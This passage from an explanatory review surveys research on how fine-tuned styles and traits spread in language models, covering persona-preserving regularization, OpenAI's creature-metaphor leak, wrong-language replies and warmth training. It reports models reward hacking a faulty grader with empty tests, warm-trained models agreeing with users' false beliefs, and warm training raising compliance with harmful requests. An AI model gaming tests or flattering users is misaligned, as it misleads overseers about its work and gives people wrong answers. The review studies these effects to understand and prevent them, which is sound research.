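Matching a prompt to the default reduced narrowness in all nine conditions tested, which is the best causal evidence for the model. Removing 94% of the mentor prompt's distance from the default nearly eliminated narrowness for the two content traits, flattery and reward hacking, but reduced it by only about a sixth for the goblin style. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B wrote the goblin answers while playing this same mentor, so the style may suit the mentor prompt better than any other.

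The unrelated roles also give an idea of the noise. Flattery's narrowness fell by 9 points there, although the mentor's distance had barely changed.

### Persona-preserving regularization

If habits spread because training alters the default persona, protecting the default should confine them. Persona-preserving regularization adds a second term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \overline{D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}\big)}$$

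The task term is the usual one, calculated under the training prompt. In the new term, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the word probabilities of the model before and during fine-tuning, both under the default prompt, with no added system message. The bar marks an average over user questions. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that at some point in a reply the original model gives "goblin" a probability of 0.1% and fine-tuning has raised it to 30%. Treating every other word as a single alternative, the penalty is

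$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.3} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.7} \approx 0.35 \text{ nats}$$

This penalty applies only under the default prompt, so the model can still mention goblins under the training prompt. A version that needs less compute, which Zhao and colleagues call replay, has the original model write answers under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data.

They tested both versions with the training prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the hardest case because habits spread most readily from it. The table gives the rate of each behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning and with the penalty.

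| Behaviour and model | Ordinary: training prompt | Ordinary: other prompts | Penalty: training prompt | Penalty: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Goblins, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Reward hacking, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The style trait stayed almost entirely confined to the training prompt and didn't weaken there. Reward hacking spread beyond it more, particularly in Llama. Replay gave similar results for both traits. Another test used risky financial advice, and the intended trigger was a meaningless system prompt that stated a session number. Without the penalty, the trained model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with that prompt and 48.8% without it, so an arbitrary prompt doesn't always confine a trait. With the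 penalty, the rate without the prompt fell to 3.3%.

A penalty applied at only one prompt thus suppressed traits under many others. This is causal evidence that the prompts share something, but it doesn't show that they share a persona, because the penalty also gives the model a contrast that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. The model is trained to show the trait with this system prompt and not without it. A model could learn to treat the training prompt as a cue from that contrast alone.

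In reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues tested the method only on reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader that let the model supply its own test function, so an empty test earned full marks. After ordinary training, the model used this cheat in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt. With regularization, the rate was at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, and accuracy was about the same.

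This version reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence. In the goblin example, this raises the penalty about fourfold, to 1.46 nats, because the reversed form more heavily penalizes outputs that the original model hardly ever produced. A new cheat is one of these outputs, so training has fewer chances to reward it.

A standard penalty, which holds the model near its original behaviour under the training prompt, also eliminated the cheating. Persona-preserving regularization was 3 to 5 points more accurate on 150 test problems, averaged over three runs, but that difference is too small to be confident about. Nobody has yet tried this regularization on a style learned from rewards. It might prevent the style from spreading, but it might also prevent the model from learning the style at all, which wouldn't help a developer who wants it under one persona.

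### Spread from one topic to another

All these experiments vary the system prompt. A habit can also spread from one subject to another, as when a model that learned to give dangerous medical advice also gives dangerous advice about home repairs. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single topic and compared how often a trait appeared on that topic and on others.

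The two rates follow a straight line once each has gone through the probit transform. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the training topic, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on another topic, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the transform. Take an invented line with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions should then do so on about 31% of repair questions, and one that has reached 90% on medicine should reach about 61% on repairs.

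For a given pair of topics, the five models fell close to one line when training updated all their layers. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line but did not shift the line itself. Weight decay and low-rank updates, two standard ways to restrain fine-tuning, changed the slope by at most 0.13 in the model where Mukherjee and colleagues varied them. Using these settings to reduce the spread therefore mostly produces a model that has learned less.

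Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's average. The rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. Of the same 547,156 replies, 25.4% counted as unsafe under one rubric and 4.3% under another, though the slopes were similar under both.

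The slope does depend on which layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues restricted training to three consecutive layers. For unsafe medical advice and repair questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The later layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics. They also compared pairs of models that had learned the trait equally well on the training topic. Training the last layers reduced unsafe advice on other topics by a median of only 2 points across all these comparisons, because many of the models had barely learned the trait. The median reduction was 28 points where both models had reached at least 50%.

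The choice of layers is an intervention, so its effect on spread is causal, but the reason for the effect is unknown. Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it writes, produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, and its slopes had no consistent relation to depth. This is evidence against the explanation that later layers simply have less to do with broad behaviour, since steering might then be expected to show the same pattern as the choice of layers.

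Flattery, by contrast, appeared about as often on new topics as on the training topic, whichever layers the training updated. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that flattery generalizes more easily. The form of the questions may explain part of this. In the flattery training examples, the user introduces himself and states a mistaken belief, such as that people can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor. This format can act as a cue, and the unsafe-advice examples have no such cue. The test questions on other topics come from the same source, and if they share the format, the cue appears in every domain.

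*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast by training models to play a character on one topic and testing them on others, including health and car maintenance. Flattering and hallucinating characters scored much higher on the new topics than an evil one. These scores alone don't show whether a trait spreads less or the model learned it less well, but comparing both rates on one line can help distinguish the two.

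### What this leaves open for style

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two traits, unsafe advice and flattery, and ran an additional experiment that measured the accuracy of reading comprehension answers. None of these is a style trait, so new experiments are needed before the line and its slopes can be applied to styles such as capitals or verse.

The existing style results don't fill the gap because they are too extreme. A model that writes in capitals nearly all the time, on maths and on everything else, gives only one point in the corner of the graph, and estimating the slope requires points in between. An experimenter could get them by stopping the training early or lowering the learning rate, then measuring how often the model writes in capitals on maths and on several other subjects. The slope is probably not as shallow as it is for unsafe advice, because almost any reply can be written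 in capitals. The rates on new topics may well match those on the training topic, as they do for flattery.

Layer depth might also affect capitals and unsafe advice differently. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, similarity near the output best predicted the return of capitals. If the last few layers are enough to produce capitals, training only those layers could reduce the spread of unsafe advice without changing the spread of capitals. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

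The small size of the models tested also limits these findings. The persona experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and the others used models with 7 to 14 billion, far fewer than leading commercial systems have. The topic results do hold across several model families, including Falcon Mamba, whose architecture differs from the rest. When Zhao and colleagues taught a small model to mention goblins under a playful-mentor prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, but in OpenAI's deployed product, creature metaphors spread beyond a similar nerdy persona. Model size could explain the difference, but so could training on rewards or the earlier rounds of training that a commercial model goes through.

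## Style leakage in deployed models: creature metaphors and replies in the wrong language

The best-documented style leak in a commercial model is the spread of creature metaphors through OpenAI's GPT-5 series, because OpenAI published its own investigation. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in its replies a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

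Percentages like these mean little without a starting rate. If one reply in 100,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, a 175% rise would bring the rate to 2.75 in 100,000, and hardly any user would notice. OpenAI wasn't alarmed at the time, and it investigated further only when the mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

### The Nerdy personality and its reward

ChatGPT offers several personalities, which are preset tones that users can choose, each with its own system prompt. Under GPT-5.4, creature words were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy". Its prompt described a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor, a phrase that Zhao and colleagues reused to make their laboratory goblin answers. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

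$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. This ratio alone doesn't show that training had gone wrong, because the prompt encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often.

To audit its training rewards, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with goblins or gremlins and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for scoring the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no preference would do so in about half. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favour. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about once in 75 tries with 21 datasets,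 and less often with more.

The audit compared whole answers, so those that mentioned goblins may have scored well because they were more playful throughout. Scoring the same answer twice, once with "little goblin" and once with "little problem", would isolate the effect of the word. The model would probably learn to mention goblins even if the word itself didn't raise the score, because the reward applies to the whole answer.

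### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

This reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without that prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Suppose the share of Nerdy replies that mention goblins rose from 2% to 6%, and the share for other replies started at one seventy-eighth of the Nerdy share. The share for other replies would then rise from about 0.026% to 0.077%. Both shares would triple, but the Nerdy share would rise by four percentage points and the other by about 0.05.

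Scale may explain part of the contrast with the laboratory goblins, which mostly appeared only with the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues measured spread in percentage points, and a tripling from 0.026% is a rise of only about 0.05 points. In a product with a very large number of users, the same tripling produces many more goblin mentions, and so more complaints.

Learn AI Repeat's newsletter article *ChatGPT Goblins* reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Charter97's *OpenAI объяснила, откуда в ChatGPT взялись «гоблины»* (2026), a Russian-language news report on OpenAI's findings, gives the same figure and adds that mentions rose under every personality, but most under Nerdy. If training had strengthened a general tendency to mention goblins and the Nerdy prompt merely amplified it, we would expect mentions to rise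 by about the same factor under every personality. Tripling the rate of a rare word, for example, adds about 1.1 to its log-odds, whatever the starting rate.

This unevenness is compatible with the habit spreading most to the personalities most similar to Nerdy. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments with capitals, the habit likewise returned most under prompts that the model processed like the training prompt. Testing this explanation would require measuring the rise for each personality and checking whether it was largest in those closest to Nerdy. The uneven rise doesn't contradict OpenAI's tracking, because that followed the model during training, while the comparison between releases also reflects every other change OpenAI made.

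A model can also pick up a habit from its training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours playful answers, some of those answers mention goblins, and the model then produces more of them. When developers later use the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to mention goblins even without the prompt that first elicited them. A fix therefore has to address the training data too, because removing the reward doesn't change the answers already in it.

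### The fixes and the return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Most of that drop can be explained without any change in the model. Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of all mentions, so moving its users to personalities with the ordinary rate would cut the total by about 66%.

The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and OpenAI identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a word filter has to distinguish such uses from tics to avoid deleting answers about frogs.

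GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it launched without the Nerdy personality. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward was the original source. To show that, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether they received the reward, and it reports no such experiment.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to GPT-5.5's system prompt in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the line, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. The line does not change the model's weights, so it works only where it is present. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it.

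### Counts from outside OpenAI

People outside OpenAI can check how often the words appear, but not the rewards or the training data. Users had noticed the goblins before OpenAI explained them. pants2 started a Hacker News discussion titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, in which one commenter proposed that such metaphors are efficient, since "gremlin" conveys the idea of a hidden, unpredictable fault in one word. That could explain why the model uses the word at all, but not why two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from one personality.

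Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) refers to the blogger's earlier post about ChatGPT's frequent use of "gremlin" and "chaos gremlins" in casual conversation. The blogger traced this to the social network Tumblr. If so, the model had already learned the phrase from its original training on web text, and a reward for playfulness would only have made it more frequent.

Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) reproduces a press report that Arena, a site that evaluates AI models, found more mentions of goblins, gremlins and trolls in GPT-5.5's answers, particularly when the model wasn't in its high-thinking mode. Arena's independent count supports OpenAI's claim of an increase without relying on OpenAI's own traffic.

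*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post from just before OpenAI's explanation, reports a small test that its author took as evidence against the goblin mentions being a side effect of reinforcement learning. The test consisted of a few short prompts, each run ten times on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Asked for a favourite word that begins with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times in ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 replies. The author thought a side effect of reinforcement learning ought to have shown up in such prompts, and leaned towards a weak habit that coding personas bring out.

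However, the test was unlikely to detect the habit OpenAI describes. All the runs used high reasoning effort, the setting where Arena saw less of it. The questions asked for words and topics, but the reported habit is using creatures as metaphors. Finding no goblins in ten replies is also consistent with a true rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Outside evidence therefore supports the increase in creature words, but the explanation for it comes only from OpenAI. The steps OpenAI describes are plausible, and it had no obvious reason to invent a mistake of its own. However, nobody else can inspect the Nerdy traffic, rerun the reward audit or read the fine-tuning data.

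It is also unclear whether the repair worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced new models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Nobody appears to have published a count of creature words for either. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on verbal habits. Counting creature words before and after the data filter, with the "no goblins" instruction removed, would show whether the filter removed the habit from the weights.

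### Language confusion

Independent researchers know much more about replies in the wrong language, partly because many of the affected models are open. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) defines language confusion as a failure to write consistently in the language the user wants. Given a question in Arabic, a model might reply entirely in English, or reply in Arabic with a few lines or single words in English. The paper's benchmark covers 15 languages and tests whether a model answers in the language of the question and whether it can switch when a user explicitly asks for another language.

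A common score is the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. It is strict, since a single English line makes an otherwise Arabic response fail. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses this measure and treats it as more fundamental than task performance, because a correct reply doesn't help a user who can't read it.

*TLPO* (2026) checks the language of individual words. Its detector accepts a word only if all its characters belong to the target language, with exceptions for things like web addresses and units. A manual check of 10,937 detected errors found only 9 false alarms. The rule works well for Arabic or Chinese, but it can't detect an English word in a French sentence, because the two languages share the same letters.

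The most familiar form of language confusion is a drift into English. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama3-8B often switches language from one line to the next, mostly to English. A model trained mainly on English text has a strong prior for English, which the user's language has to outweigh at every line.

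Models that reply in the wrong language sometimes switch to one other than English. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested five models by putting one irrelevant foreign-language sentence before factual questions. When the sentence was in Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B gave 58% of its answers in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. This can easily happen in a product that searches documents and pastes passages into the prompt, because the passages may be in several languages.

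The same experiment shows how a change of style can look like a loss of knowledge. Automatic scoring marked 71% of the answers after the Hindi sentence as hallucinations. A manual review of 148 answers that had switched script, and had been correct without the distraction, found that 120 were still correct. Counting these as correct lowered the hallucination rate to 47%. About a quarter of all the answers had therefore been marked wrong only because of their script, while the remaining errors were in content.

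### Language mixing in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to switch languages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples. It solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and moved between languages. Rewards for correct answers don't discourage this, since a proof that starts in English and ends in Chinese gets the same reward as one that stays in English.

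For the next model, R1, DeepSeek made two changes, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes. It first fine-tuned the model on a large collection of reasoning examples, including R1-Zero's own reasoning after filtering and correction by human annotators. It then added a reward for staying in one language. This reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and for reasoning tasks it adds to the reward for accuracy:

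$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the language reward adds the fraction of words in the target language. A correct solution with 60% of its words in that language then scores 1.6, a correct solution entirely in that language scores 2, and a wrong solution entirely in that language scores 1. If a model can solve every problem of some type by mixing languages in this proportion, staying in the target language scores higher on average only when the model can still solve more than 60% of them. A language reward therefore discourages mixing, but mixing can still score higher when it improves accuracy a great deal.

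DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that language consistency steadily worsened without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning they can read. The test model had only 7 billion parameters, so the effect on R1's own scores may have been different.

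Language mixing was still common in reasoning models in 2026. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave eight models maths problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. On the hardest problems, four of the five reasoning models answered in the right language less than 90% of the time in six or seven of the eight languages. Two of the three models without a reasoning mode stayed above 90% in every language, and the third fell short in only one.

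A model's reply language can change abruptly as problems get harder. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 98.1% of its answers to easy Bengali problems in Bengali, but only 0.5% at the next level of difficulty. Its reasoning switched languages at the same point, and in three languages its accuracy rose even though the problems were harder.

| Language | Reasoning in that language, easy problems | Reasoning in that language, medium problems | Accuracy, easy problems | Accuracy, medium problems |
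|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems once it shifts to a language in which it is stronger. The Swahili figures fit this well. The model solves 4.5% of school problems but 35.7% of harder ones, so Swahili probably held it back. However, these figures come from different problems. A more direct test would give the model the same problems twice, once with its reasoning held in Swahili and once in English.

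If switching does improve accuracy, a language reward lowers accuracy more in Swahili than DeepSeek's ablation would suggest. But the reasoning and the answer can be in different languages, which may be the best arrangement for a user who reads only the answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, at any level of difficulty, yet it answered in the right language at least 90% of the time for all eight languages, even on the hardest problems.

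### When fine-tuning teaches the wrong language

In all of these failures, the model doesn't follow the user's language, but it hasn't necessarily learned a habit of replying in another. Llama's Hindi answers depended on a Hindi sentence in the prompt. The distilled model's switch in Bengali is harder to classify. It was fine-tuned on R1's outputs, which were probably mostly in English and Chinese, so it may have learned to do difficult maths in those languages. It may also have been weak in Bengali before fine-tuning. Testing the model from before fine-tuning would help separate these explanations, because a habit learned in fine-tuning should be weaker or absent there.

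Anthropic found a clear case of a learned language habit while testing Claude Opus 4.6. Early training checkpoints sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. A drift towards the model's strongest language can't explain this, because the replies switched away from English.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated replies in the wrong language with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. For one English message that got a Russian reply, the idea that the writer's first language was really Russian recurred in the descriptions. The message mentioned vodka, but the model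 still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. Across five conversations with different languages, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the reply switched to it.

Such descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers also looked through the training data. They found malformed examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in its original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, attributes the wrong-language replies to this data.

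Like the Spanish capitals dataset, the faulty data paired English questions with foreign answers, but it contained several languages. A model can reduce its loss on such data more by guessing the original language from small clues in the translated prompt than by always replying in Russian. The idea that the user is "really" Russian is such a guess. The habit therefore depended on hints of translation in the prompt. A test on ordinary English prompts might have missed it, and so might a filter that checked prompts and replies separately, since each was fluent on its own. Comparing the language of each prompt with that of its reply would have caught the error, as long as the check exempted genuine translation requests.

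## When training a tone changes accuracy, agreement or safety

A model can use a goblin metaphor or reply in Russian without changing any facts in its answer. Tone is harder to separate from content, because people who want to seem kind often soften bad news or let a mistake pass, and language models learn from their writing. Training a model to sound kinder might therefore make it more likely to agree with false statements, even if every answer in its training data is accurate.

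### Five models trained to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training for warmth on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection, and balanced them across factual questions, creative requests, coding, advice, refusals and other exchanges. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone, under instructions to preserve their exact meaning, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

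Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the full rewriting instructions. These call for the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", contractions and an inclusive "we", which are matters of style. They also call for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, which can add claims. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, but if 3% of all the replies had gained an unfounded reassurance, a sample of 50 would have about a one in five chance of including none of them.

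The fine-tuned models became warmer, according to both human raters and an automatic score. The score uses GPT-2, an older model, to compare how probable a reply is after phrases like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Warmth levelled off after two passes through the training data, so the researchers tested the models at that point.

The tests used four sets of questions with checkable answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative) and a set on disinformation. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o judged the answers. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that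 controls for model and task. The abstract also reports rises of 10 to 30 points, which can only describe particular models or kinds of question, since the average for every task is below 10.

In one published example, a Mistral-Small model trained to sound warm was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. The published question contains no claim for the model to agree with, and the answer is wrong because Swinney succeeded the leader who resigned.

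### Sad users and false beliefs

The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or how much depended on the answer. The gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

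In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London. The warm models had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

Part of this wider gap could arise because false beliefs also raised the original models' error rates, and the same increase in odds can add more percentage points to a higher starting rate. On ordinary questions, the regression estimates that warm training multiplies the odds of an error by $e^{0.4266} \approx 1.53$. That factor raises an error rate of 20% by 7.7 points, to 27.7%, and a rate of 40% by 10.5 points, to 50.5%. It can't add more than 10.6 points to any starting rate. The figure for false beliefs is barely above that limit, but the figure for sadness is well above it, so warm training must have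 had a stronger effect on replies to sad users.

### Checks against ordinary fine-tuning damage

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had become worse in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters instead of 877, but errors still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

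The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made consistently fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The preprint reported this check for only two models. The journal version added GPT-4o, and the main estimate of 7.43 points did not change.

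Cold training isn't a neutral comparison, though. Practice in giving concise, direct answers might improve a model's performance on short factual questions and hide damage from the fine-tuning itself. The researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so each cold reply had been rewritten twice. They also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because its training was less stable, and this gave it less opportunity to change. A model trained on the original ChatGPT replies would be a better comparison, but neither version of the study includes one.

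### Training on the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran this comparison on three models with about 8 billion parameters. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They then trained each model once on the original replies and once on warm rewrites made with a prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues. The effect of warm training on accuracy then splits into two parts:

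$$\text{warm} - \text{base} = (\text{plain} - \text{base}) + (\text{warm} - \text{plain})$$

Here "base" is accuracy before fine-tuning, "plain" is accuracy after training on the original replies, and "warm" is accuracy after training on the rewrites. The first bracket is the effect of training on the original replies, and the second is the effect of rewriting them.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
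|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 66% | 74% | 59% |
| | Original replies | 64% | 65% | 57% |
| | Warm rewrites | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 54% | 82% | 66% |
| | Original replies | 49% | 73% | 63% |
| | Warm rewrites | 45% | 76% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | None | 49% | 73% | 68% |
| | Original replies | 35% | 70% | 58% |
| | Warm rewrites | 44% | 71% | 59% |

Across the three models and three tests, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so the warm rewriting did not lower average accuracy any further. Single differences of about four points, such as Llama's on TriviaQA, are weak evidence because the sampling error with 500 questions is about three points.

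Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the single questions in the tests. When they trained the same models on 4,803 examples from datasets close to the tests, all with warm answers, the average loss on these three tests was only 0.6 points. This fits their explanation, but practice on medical exam questions could also have hidden a loss due to warmth, and this time they didn't train a plain version for comparison.

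Warm training on this second dataset did lower the three models' scores, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on MASK, an honesty test that measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it otherwise gives. Versions whose tone suited the subject, firm for a user's mistakes and warm for emotional support, scored higher than the warm versions for all three models. Firm answers may contain more corrections than warm ones, so tone was probably not the only difference.

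### What remains of the accuracy claim

The second study does not simply overturn the first. Shi and colleagues trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, at twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and this heavier training may have done more general damage. Cold training on ShareGPT conversations also did little harm to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

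The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, so the model could not hedge or reassure. Ibrahim and colleagues had likewise found little change on a multiple-choice test and saw their effect in free-text answers.

The second study largely doesn't test the finding about false beliefs. Its sycophancy test measures how often a model, when asked for an opinion on philosophy, politics or research, picks the view the user has already expressed. All three models did so at least 93% of the time before any fine-tuning, so warm training had little room to increase the rate. Shi and colleagues did add emotional sentences to factual questions. On medical reasoning, these lowered the original Llama's score by 14 points and a warm version's by 4. The original sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. But the study didn't combine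 emotions with false beliefs about checkable facts, the case where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gap.

Their prompting experiments even give the earlier claim some support. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA score fell from 55.0% to 42.6%. The experiments involved no fine-tuning, so a mismatch in the training data can't explain the drops. TriviaQA scoring required an exact match, so some correct but chatty answers may have been marked wrong. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 39.0% to 64.6% under the same instruction, possibly because the long prompt helped it organize its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 74.6% on TriviaQA when the prompt asked for warmth only on emotional subjects.

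Fine-tuning a model on warm replies can make it less accurate, but for small models and ordinary questions, fine-tuning on the original replies may reduce accuracy just as much. Warmth itself remains a plausible cause of the extra errors with sad or mistaken users. Training the first study's five models on the original 3,667 replies, with the same settings and free-text tests, could show whether it is.

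### Warmth and harmful requests

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models still refused harmful requests, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warm training can make models less likely to refuse. Cheung and Yang trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on warm rewrites of ShareGPT replies. Two of the four complied more often with direct harmful requests, and one complied more often with a second set of mostly indirect requests. Heavier training may explain the disagreement, since they used a learning rate 20 times that of the open models in the earlier study and trained for up to five passes through the data.

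The choice of emotional data also made a large difference. Cheung and Yang trained Mistral-7B on two datasets of supportive conversation, each cut to 1,431 examples. One raised compliance with direct harmful requests from 59.7% to 88.3%, and the other lowered it to 44.3%. These opposite effects suggest that warmth was not the only cause.

Cheung and Yang suggest that models learn warmth and compliance together because the warm reply in ordinary chat data is nearly always the compliant one. To separate the two, they had GPT-4o rewrite the user's messages to be low in agreeableness, a trait whose low end includes scepticism, bluntness and resistance to social pressure. GPT-4o then rewrote the replies to be warm and to calm the user without mirroring hostility or endorsing a harmful premise. The new data contains no harmful requests or safety labels.

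| | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Original user messages** | Not tested | Ordinary warm training |
| **Disagreeable user messages** | User-only version | Full version, with de-escalation |

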